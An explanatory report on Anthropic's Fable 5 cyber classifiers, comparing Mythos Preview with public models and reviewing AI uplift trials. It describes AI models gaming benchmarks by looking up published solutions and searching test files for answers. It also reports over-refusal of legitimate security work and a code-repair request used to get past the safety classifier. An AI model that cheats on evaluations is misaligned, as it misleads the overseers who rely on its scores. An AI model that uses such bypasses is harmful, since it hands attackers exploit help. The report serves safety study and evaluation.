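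The code that demonstrated how to exploit one flaw is harder to classify. The July list puts exploit development under high-risk dual use and makes no exception for easy exploits. If the code was a working exploit, the repair request got past the margin and produced something Fable 5 should block. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same code, which is a good reason to think it did little harm but does not change its category. If the code only triggered the flaw to check a patch, "minor" is a fair description. Outsiders cannot tell which it was without seeing the code.

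The three kinds also combine how harmful the behaviour is with how many tasks the bypass works on. A request to repair code is not tied to one program or flaw, so it could in principle work on a lot of software. It would still count as minor if it never led to harmful behaviour.

Testing before launch had focused on more serious failures. Participants in a public bounty programme made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. They found only two bypasses, both limited to particular tasks that Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use. A private programme received 2,000 submissions, none successful. The testing company 10a Labs tried for 20 hours to make Claude Opus 4.8 produce ransomware with Fable 5's safeguards in place, and failed.

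Amazon's researchers then found their bypass within days. The two results are compatible because people trying to produce ransomware may not think to report that a model repaired some code. The testing was also small compared with public use. If 60,000 users each spent one minute looking for a bypass, they would match the 1,000 hours of testing.

### The retrained classifier

After the Amazon report, Anthropic retrained the classifier with help from the government, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

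Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, so someone whose repair request triggers the classifier may still learn about them unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. The new classifier therefore does little to keep the reported vulnerabilities from anyone. Its main benefit is to stop the same request from uncovering harder vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find, if the request could ever do that.

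The 99% is hard to interpret because Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false positives during routine coding. A classifier that blocked every request would stop the technique in 100% of cases, but it would also block all routine coding.

The main outside assessment comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing centre of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the export controls. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Amazon's researchers had already got past the old safeguards, so "extraordinarily strong" cannot mean impossible to bypass.

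CAISI does not appear to have published its own findings on Fable 5, so its methods and results are unknown. Its silence is not a sign of disagreement, since administration officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. CAISI and its British counterpart had already tested several earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers and found a range of weaknesses, as Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes.

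### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so

share of blocks that are correct = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

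About 99 out of every 100 people who see a block have done nothing wrong. The result depends on the classifier's settings and on how common harmful requests are:

| | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 99 of 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Wider margin, blocking 5% of harmless requests | 100 of 100 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| More precise classifier, blocking 0.4% of harmless requests | 99 of 100 | about 4,000 | 2.4% |
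| Original classifier, but 10,000 requests are harmful | 9,900 of 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% |

The wider margin stops one more harmful request and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. That may be a good trade if that harmful request would have helped someone shut down a hospital, but a very poor one if it would have revealed a flaw that any scanner can find. The right width therefore depends on the uplift from the harmful requests it catches, as well as on their number. The more precise classifier avoids this trade-off, but developing it requires better training data or a better model, because moving the boundary isn't enough.

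False positives also affect some users more than others. Suppose that 20,000 of the million requests concern security and that all the false positives are among them. The overall false positive rate is still 1%, but the classifiers block about half of the security requests. This helps explain how Anthropic could report handovers in under 5% of sessions while CyberScoop reported complaints from security workers that Fable 5 would not do basic defensive tasks. The 5% figure is an average over all users and includes both correct and mistaken blocks.

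Tests in other fields show a similar pattern. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures cut Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%, though its overall score fell much less. The handover to Opus reduces the loss. In a separate test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 22.0% when tasks handed to Opus 4.8 were included. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get this handover only if they set it up.

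The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can also block a request unexpectedly. A programmer who makes an innocent request may be blocked because of something in code they did not write. Joseph Perla, a company founder, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

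### How the rules changed in later models

Anthropic has since loosened its rules on finding vulnerabilities and now treats source code, which programmers write, differently from compiled binaries, the machine-readable programs that users run. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says users of Opus 5, a less capable model than Fable 5, can scan source code for vulnerabilities, but requests to scan binaries, generate exploits or carry out penetration tests may go to Opus 4.8.

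Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, adopted the same distinction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and safety tests, explains that people who search binaries for flaws are more often attackers without access to the source code. Code work now falls as follows:

| Request | Fable 5, July 2026 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a flaw already identified | Allowed, with false positives | Allowed, with fewer false positives |
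| Find a flaw in source code that other models can find | Often blocked, as part of the safety margin | Allowed |
| Find a flaw in source code that other models cannot find | Blocked | Allowed, with no stated exception |
| Find a flaw in a compiled binary | Blocked | Blocked |
| Write an exploit | Blocked | Blocked |

This rule is easier for a classifier to apply, because distinguishing source code from a binary doesn't require information about what other models can do. But the rule only roughly indicates who is asking, because anyone, including an attacker, can download the source code of open-source software, which much of the internet runs on.

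Less than three months after the shutdown, Anthropic was openly allowing much of what the repair request had elicited. Before the release of Fable 5.1, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 24 scenarios, each with one file of code containing a known vulnerability. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to produce a working exploit. Anthropic counted all of these outputs as permitted use. They closely resemble Moussouris's description of the Amazon report. The rule change is consistent with Anthropic's view that the June bypass was minor, but it is not independent evidence for that view because Anthropic wrote both sets of rules.

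Some of Anthropic's test results support allowing requests to find flaws while blocking requests to write exploits. With safeguards off, the company had its models try to find and exploit flaws in open-source software. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 did so in 79.4%. But in a test on an old version of Firefox, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. These results suggest that letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find flaws adds little to what Opus 5 already offers, while letting them use it to write exploits would add a lot.

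Later results are less reassuring. Mythos 5.2, released in November, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm also confirmed a set of bugs found by Mythos, and all the other frontier models the firm tested had missed one in six of them. These missed bugs are the high-uplift vulnerabilities that Anthropic wanted to withhold in July. If the public version, Fable 5.2, follows the September rule, its users can look for such flaws in any source code they have.

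The system card also concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's classifiers intervened throughout the company's cyber tests and Opus 4.8 did the tasks instead. That conclusion holds for the tasks tested but does not extend to searching source code, which Fable 5.1 may now do itself.

Fable 5.1's safeguards work in two stages. A probe screens all traffic for cybersecurity content, and a language model trained as a classifier then examines whatever the probe flags. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was more capable. The company expected more false positives than with Opus 5 but significantly fewer than with Fable 5 at launch.

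Fable 5.1's safeguards resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's did. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they obtained one, but a less capable model had supplied the decisive steps. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity bypass but acknowledged that its classifiers were not perfect.

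Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5. The announcement also describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the drop came from allowing users to look for vulnerabilities, a change that reduces interruptions even if the classifier is no better at recognising harm.

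Pogorelec reports that in early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. The two 60% reductions can't be multiplied, because one counts interruptions per Claude Code session and the other counts blocks across several products. Neither measures what share of the remaining blocks are mistakes. As of September, Anthropic charged for some requests blocked by its other classifiers, because it said those had the lowest false positive rates, but did not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before the model had begun to answer. This suggests that the cybersecurity classifiers make mistakes more often.

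## Claude Mythos Preview compared with tools already public

In April 2026, two months before it released Fable 5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Security companies and researchers soon compared it with publicly available models. Their evidence supports Anthropic's claim of a leap in ability much more strongly for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

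### Anthropic's claims and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

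Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to have models similar to Claude Mythos Preview before long, and it did not yet have safeguards it trusted to block the model's most dangerous outputs. It therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and checking and patching them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

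The technical evidence came from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a real attacker would have had more work to do.

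The same post claims a smaller advantage for Mythos Preview in finding flaws than in writing exploits. It describes public frontier models as "extremely competent" at finding flaws and reports that Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere the team looked. Mythos Preview found more vulnerabilities, including more severe ones. Anthropic's case for restricting the model therefore depended mainly on its skill at writing exploits.

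Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. For some, it published cryptographic hashes, which reveal nothing about a document's contents but will let Anthropic prove later that it had the document in April. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did test the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described it as a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly.

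### Epoch AI's review

Two months later, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered the public evidence and combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, into a single index. Scores on the index had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a public model from the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

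Mythos Preview is seven months ahead of the trend, but its lead over the best public model matters more for uplift because attackers can already use that model. Based on the two estimates, Mythos Preview is roughly four months of normal progress ahead of GPT-5.5, though this figure is very uncertain because the intervals overlap.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people mistakenly concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing members received. The best models also already scored close to the maximum on many of the older benchmarks.

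Newer, harder benchmarks showed a clear gap between the models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which outside academics built from 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Each model received the flawed program and the patch, and had to write an exploit. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running code of the attacker's choice, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that level on any of them with the same software and 300-turn limit. On a second benchmark, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself on both benchmarks, though ExploitBench's creators verified the results and transcripts.

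The ability to find flaws was harder to assess, because Epoch AI knew of no source-code benchmark for it that was still difficult enough. So it looked at public records of vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations. The number of high- and critical-severity entries was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits a large jump in ability, but Glasswing members had also just received a lot of free computing power for the search, and an older model with the same amount might have found many of the same flaws.

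The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and counted the crashes each model caused, since a crash often indicates a flaw. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 of the milder kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. Mythos Preview also reached the most severe level, full control of the program, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did.

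Epoch AI also considers curl, a data transfer program that is among the most heavily audited in the world. Several AI tools had already scanned it when Mythos Preview found one new low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. This result is a reasonable measure of what Mythos Preview added for curl, but a poor way to rank the tools, because a later tool can find only what earlier ones missed.

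Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Part of this advantage comes from its skill with exploits, because showing that a flaw can cause damage confirms that the flaw is real.

### Reproductions with small models

The best-known challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE within days of the announcement. AISLE has its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the result. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, describes giving small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Most were open-weight models, which anyone can download.

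In the main test, eight models each received one flawed function from the FreeBSD operating system, with some explanation of how the system used it. Each had one attempt and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments developers charge by. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model produced a full explanation of it, another produced a partial one, and a third classified the code as robust. Fort concluded that the expert system built around a model is harder to copy than the model itself.

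A reader, Chase Brower, then gave the smallest model the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the check with six models, running each one three times on each version. All 18 runs on the flawed code found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code also reported one. Only one model was right every time. A program that answered "flawed" to everything would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test, so that score alone is weak evidence that the models can tell flawed code from safe code.

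Fort added these results to the post and accepted that the prompts may have pushed the models towards finding something. He also wrote that giving the models the right function, often with hints, sets an upper bound on how well they would do searching a whole program. People who repeated the headline result did not always mention these limits. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* lists Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus among those who quoted the post, and objects that the post's result depends on very detailed context. In the comments on the essay, Fort distinguished these "toy experiments" from his company's record on live software.

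That record is better evidence, because nobody told AISLE's system where to look. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts five CVEs for AISLE and one for Anthropic in the April 2026 release of OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web. For FreeBSD, AISLE counts three for each company in one release cycle, after the showcased flaws had been patched. AISLE says it uses widely available models or ones derived from open-source models. The counts do not show how much either company spent or how long it searched. AISLE's system also took a year of specialist work to build and run, so it belongs in the public baseline for a well-funded group that could build something similar, but not for a novice.

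The most detailed reply to Fort's test came from Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), its researchers tested five public models on the same two flaws, first with the whole file and then with only the flawed function. They ran each model eight times per flaw in both conditions. With the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 40 runs for FreeBSD and 1 of 40 for OpenBSD. With only the function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every run. Most models explained part of the OpenBSD flaw, but Gemini missed it in all eight runs.

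Semgrep's headline claim is that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". Its results are less severe, since for FreeBSD the three leading models needed only to be shown the right function. But they do show that much of the difficulty lies in the search, because most attempts failed even when the model was given a single file, a small part of an operating system.

But Semgrep used simple prompts, whereas Anthropic's setup let the model run the program, test its suspicions and try again. Anthropic also made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. Public models might do much better with the same setup and budget. Vidoc Security, another security company, tried the patched cases with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) concludes that the main building blocks were already available outside Glasswing,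 but that making them work reliably was still hard.

### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison gives each model the same code, hints, tools and budget. It also repeats the runs and includes some sound code. The published tests differ on nearly all of these:

| | Anthropic's OpenBSD search | Fort's FreeBSD test | Semgrep's tests | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find unknown flaws | Recognise a known flaw | Recognise two known flaws | Exploit known flaws |
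| Code and hints | Whole program, no hints | Flawed function, with context | Whole file, then flawed function | Flawed program and its patch |
| Tools | Could run and test the program | None | Simple prompts | Same software for every model |
| Runs | About 1,000 | One per model, later three | Eight per model | Three per model, in two versions |
| Check against false positives | A second review of each report | Added later; 12 of 18 runs wrong | None reported | Automatic tests of each exploit |

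Of these four, only ExploitBench gave Mythos Preview and public models the same test. Fort showed that small models could do an easier task than the one Mythos Preview had done. In Semgrep's test, public models failed at a task closer to the original, but they had less help than Mythos Preview had. Neither result shows how the models would rank under equal conditions.

The models' tools can be equal without being identical. Uplift depends on what an attacker could do with the best public setup, so a tester should give the public model good software to work with, not just a prompt. One other model on ExploitBench's scoreboard exploited 2 of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice, but only with a proprietary system around it.

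It is hard to give models equal budgets because their prices differ so much. In July 2026, AISI gave several models up to 100 million tokens each for a simulated attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of such a run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times. Giving each model the same number of tokens is suitable for comparing skill, but spending the same amount on each better reflects what an attacker with a fixed budget could do.

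Repeated runs matter because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. GPT-5.4 picked out the right FreeBSD function from the whole file in two of Semgrep's eight runs. A tester who ran it once would most likely have reported that it could not find the flaw, while one who kept the best of eight runs would have reported that it could. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's June rerun of the Amazon findings.

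### Why false alarms decide the cost of a search

A test that includes only flawed code cannot measure how often a model flags sound code. In a real search, that rate can matter more than the rate of detection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program has 2,000 functions and one of them contains a serious flaw. A small model recognises the flaw 80% of the time when someone hands it the right function, but it also flags 10% of sound functions. If it reads the whole program, then

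false alarms = 1,999 × 10% ≈ 200

An expert who needs an hour for each flag would spend about 200 hours on false alarms, with a one in five chance that the real flaw isn't on the list. A stronger model might recognise the flaw equally often but flag only 0.1% of sound functions, leaving about two false alarms. Both models would score 80% on a test like Fort's original one.

A second check can make up much of the difference. Suppose that another program reviews the small model's flags, discards 95% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones:

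| | Small model | Small model with a second check | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging the real flaw | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| False alarms | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| Share of flags that are correct, on average | 0.4% | 7% | 29% |

With the second check, the small model performs close to the stronger one and may cost far less to run. This is the best argument for Fort's view that the surrounding system matters more than the model. He proposes scanning everything with cheap models and relying on the system to remove their mistakes.

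The plan works only if the check catches mistakes that the model itself would repeat. Simply asking the same model again may not be enough. If its errors were independent, three runs would all flag the same sound function only 0.1% of the time. But in Fort's test on repaired code, three of the six models were wrong in all three runs, which suggests that they had a fixed misunderstanding. (Repaired code closely resembles flawed code, so the 12 errors in 18 runs probably overstate how often these models would flag ordinary functions.)

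Running the program is a better check for flaws that corrupt its memory, because standard tools can detect the damage and separate real bugs from imaginary ones almost perfectly. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 such bugs Opus 4.6 sent to Firefox were real. Other flaws, such as a mistake in the rules about who may read a file, may not cause a crash, so a person still has to judge them.

### How benchmark scores can mislead

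Benchmark scores can also be wrong because the models cheat. The security company Dreadnode tested 22 models from seven developers, all with web search, on 23 exercises from Cybench, a public set of "capture the flag" challenges in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited every transcript for two kinds of cheating: looking up a published solution and searching the test environment's files for the answer. A language model judged each transcript first, a pattern-matching program looked for anything the model had missed, and a person settled the remaining disputes.

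With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average. Excluding passes that involved cheating, the average was 26.1%. All but one of the models cheated at least once. GPT-5.4 cheated on eight of the ten exercises it passed.

Cheating can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 exercises, but GPT-5.5 solved 15 honestly and Opus 4.8 only eight. When the researchers told the models not to cheat, Opus 4.8 solved 20 honestly and GPT-5.5 solved 17. Opus 4.8 could evidently do the work, but had often looked up the answer instead. Each model had only one try per exercise, and Kouremetis and colleagues say differences of four exercises or fewer could be chance, so 20 against 17 is not evidence that Opus 4.8 is better.

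When the researchers forbade cheating, the average honest score also rose to 36.0% with a mild instruction and 34.4% with a severe one. The models could therefore do more than the 26.1% figure suggests, although the 41.5% figure overstates what they did.

Mythos Preview was not among the 22 models. Cybench is one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, and if cheating also inflated other models' scores, it is hard to say whether the index makes Mythos Preview's lead look too large or too small. The newer exploit benchmarks are better protected against cheating. ExploitBench confirms each exploit automatically and scans the transcripts for cheating. ExploitGym counts a success only if the model used the intended flaw, which reduces Mythos Preview's total from 226 to 157 and that of Opus 4.6 from 36 to 15. Mythos Preview had about ten times as many successes as Opus 4.6 by this strict count,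 and about six times as many when any flaw counts. The strict count is a better test of skill with a given flaw, but the looser count is also relevant because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

### How far other models have caught up

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models are the most important test of this prediction, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and its developer cannot withdraw it.

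AISI's July tests put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer simulated attacks on company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. Both Opus models came before Mythos Preview, so the tests did not show that open-weight developers could repeat its jump.

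Later that month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, was still significantly below the latest frontier models. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored 0% on the testing company Irregular's hardest set of long attack exercises. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that Kimi K3 had now solved some of them, but the best closed models remained clearly more reliable.

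By December, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on some tests. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones, though neither completed the hardest range. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that a successful attack cost about $42. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably caught up with Mythos Preview at this kind of attack too.

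AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same, because the closed ones have also improved. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range with no planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards off, so the public would not get the same help.

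These ranges measure whether a model can carry out a long attack, but they are a weaker measure of whether it can find an unknown flaw in a large codebase. For attacks of the kind AISI simulates, Anthropic's restriction gave defenders about seven months, from April to November, before a comparable model was free to download. How much that time helped depends on how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities they patched.

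## Controlled trials of what AI adds to people's performance

Randomised controlled trials are the most direct way to measure how much a model helps the people who use it. Benchmarks show only what the model can do. In a trial, researchers randomly assign people to work either with AI and the internet or with the internet alone, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. If keen programmers adopt a new model first, a survey could show that its users are better at hacking even if the model didn't improve their skills. Random assignment balances such differences between groups, apart from chance variation, which statistical tests account for.

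### Four studies and their designs

In biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on problems they could solve at a computer. In cybersecurity, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an older study by Meta that did not assign people at random.

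| | Laboratory biology | Computer-based biology | RAND cyber trial | Meta cyber study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices | 157 people of varying skill | 62 employees, half of them security experts |
| Assignment | Random | Random for 47; the other 10 alternated in a fixed order | Random | Everyone worked first without the model, then with it |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others | Llama 3 405B |
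| Safeguards | Classifiers off | On | On | No added guardrails |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours per task | Eight hours | One hour per stage |

Most trials recruit novices, because the main worry is that AI will let many more people attempt what once took an expert. The volunteers are usually students or employees, who may not try as hard as a determined attacker. Pay can change how hard they try. The laboratory trial paid a bonus for finishing, but most people who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues received an hourly wage regardless of their score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that incentives may affect performance dramatically.

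Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so they use harmless stand-in tasks that need similar skills. In cybersecurity, these are usually exercises on practice systems. A stand-in always leaves out part of what a real attack involves. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so participants never had to obtain equipment or combine the steps into one project. Practice systems usually have no defenders who might notice an intruder.

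A trial with the safeguards off measures what someone could gain after getting past all of them, while a trial with the safeguards on measures what the released product gives an ordinary user. Researchers would need both kinds of trial to find out what a bypass adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, 14% with a safeguarded model and 22% with the same model unprotected. The safeguards then remove 8 of the 12 points of uplift. Adding a group that uses a particular bypass would show how many of those 8 points it recovers. None of the four studies had all these groups, so none measured what a request like "fix this code" adds. Even the laboratory trial switched off only the classifiers, which leaves refusal training in place, so the models could still have declined some requests.

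Researchers need to take as much care with the control group as with the group given AI, because search engines now show AI-written answers and participants can open a chatbot at home. If people in the control group use AI, the trial will underestimate uplift. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally. Excluding those four from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

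Keeping all AI away from the control group also means that these trials measure what AI adds to the internet, not what a new model adds to the full public baseline, which includes weaker models. Anthropic's trial for Claude Mythos Preview came closer to measuring the latter by comparing people who used different models. On average, people made 4.3 critical errors in a written biology plan with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card. Nobody produced a complete plan. People using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, which suggests that differences of about one error may reflect the participants more than the models.

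The people grading the work should preferably not know who had AI. In the laboratory trial, two coordinators collected samples under code names and mixed those from different groups before anyone assessed them. Participants can't be blinded, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Some may work harder, or give up sooner, because they know which group they are in.

### Results of the laboratory trial

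Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, which was how many people completed all three core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without it. The risk ratio, which is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, and a ratio above 1 would have favoured AI.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. In one of them, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). The second result meets the usual cut-off of 0.05, but neither meets the cut-off of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026)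 proposes for new causal claims partly because so many published findings fail to replicate.

The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so these 21 results are not independent evidence. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

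Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used the models most did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", though how much confidence depends on what counts as large.

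### What a finding of no difference can rule out

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. For a risk ratio, a common approximation uses logarithms. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from one trial to another, depends on the number of successes and the size of each group:

standard error = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

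The logarithm of the risk ratio, 0.79, is about −0.24. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −1.51 to 1.04. Converting back from logarithms,

95% interval for the risk ratio ≈ 0.22 to 2.83

Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The interval also includes the ratio of about 2.1 that the team had planned the trial to detect, a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%.

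The same data are more reassuring when expressed as a difference in percentage points. The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 points lower, with an approximate interval from 9 points lower to 6 points higher, which excludes the 22-point gain that the team had planned for. AI could have nearly doubled these novices' completion rate, but it probably did not turn a large share of them into competent laboratory workers. A 6-point gain would still matter for an attack that could kill many people.

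The interval for the ratio is so wide because very few people succeeded. In the formula, the terms 1/4 and 1/5 account for nearly all of the standard error. The table applies the same approximation to two invented trials with the same risk ratio:

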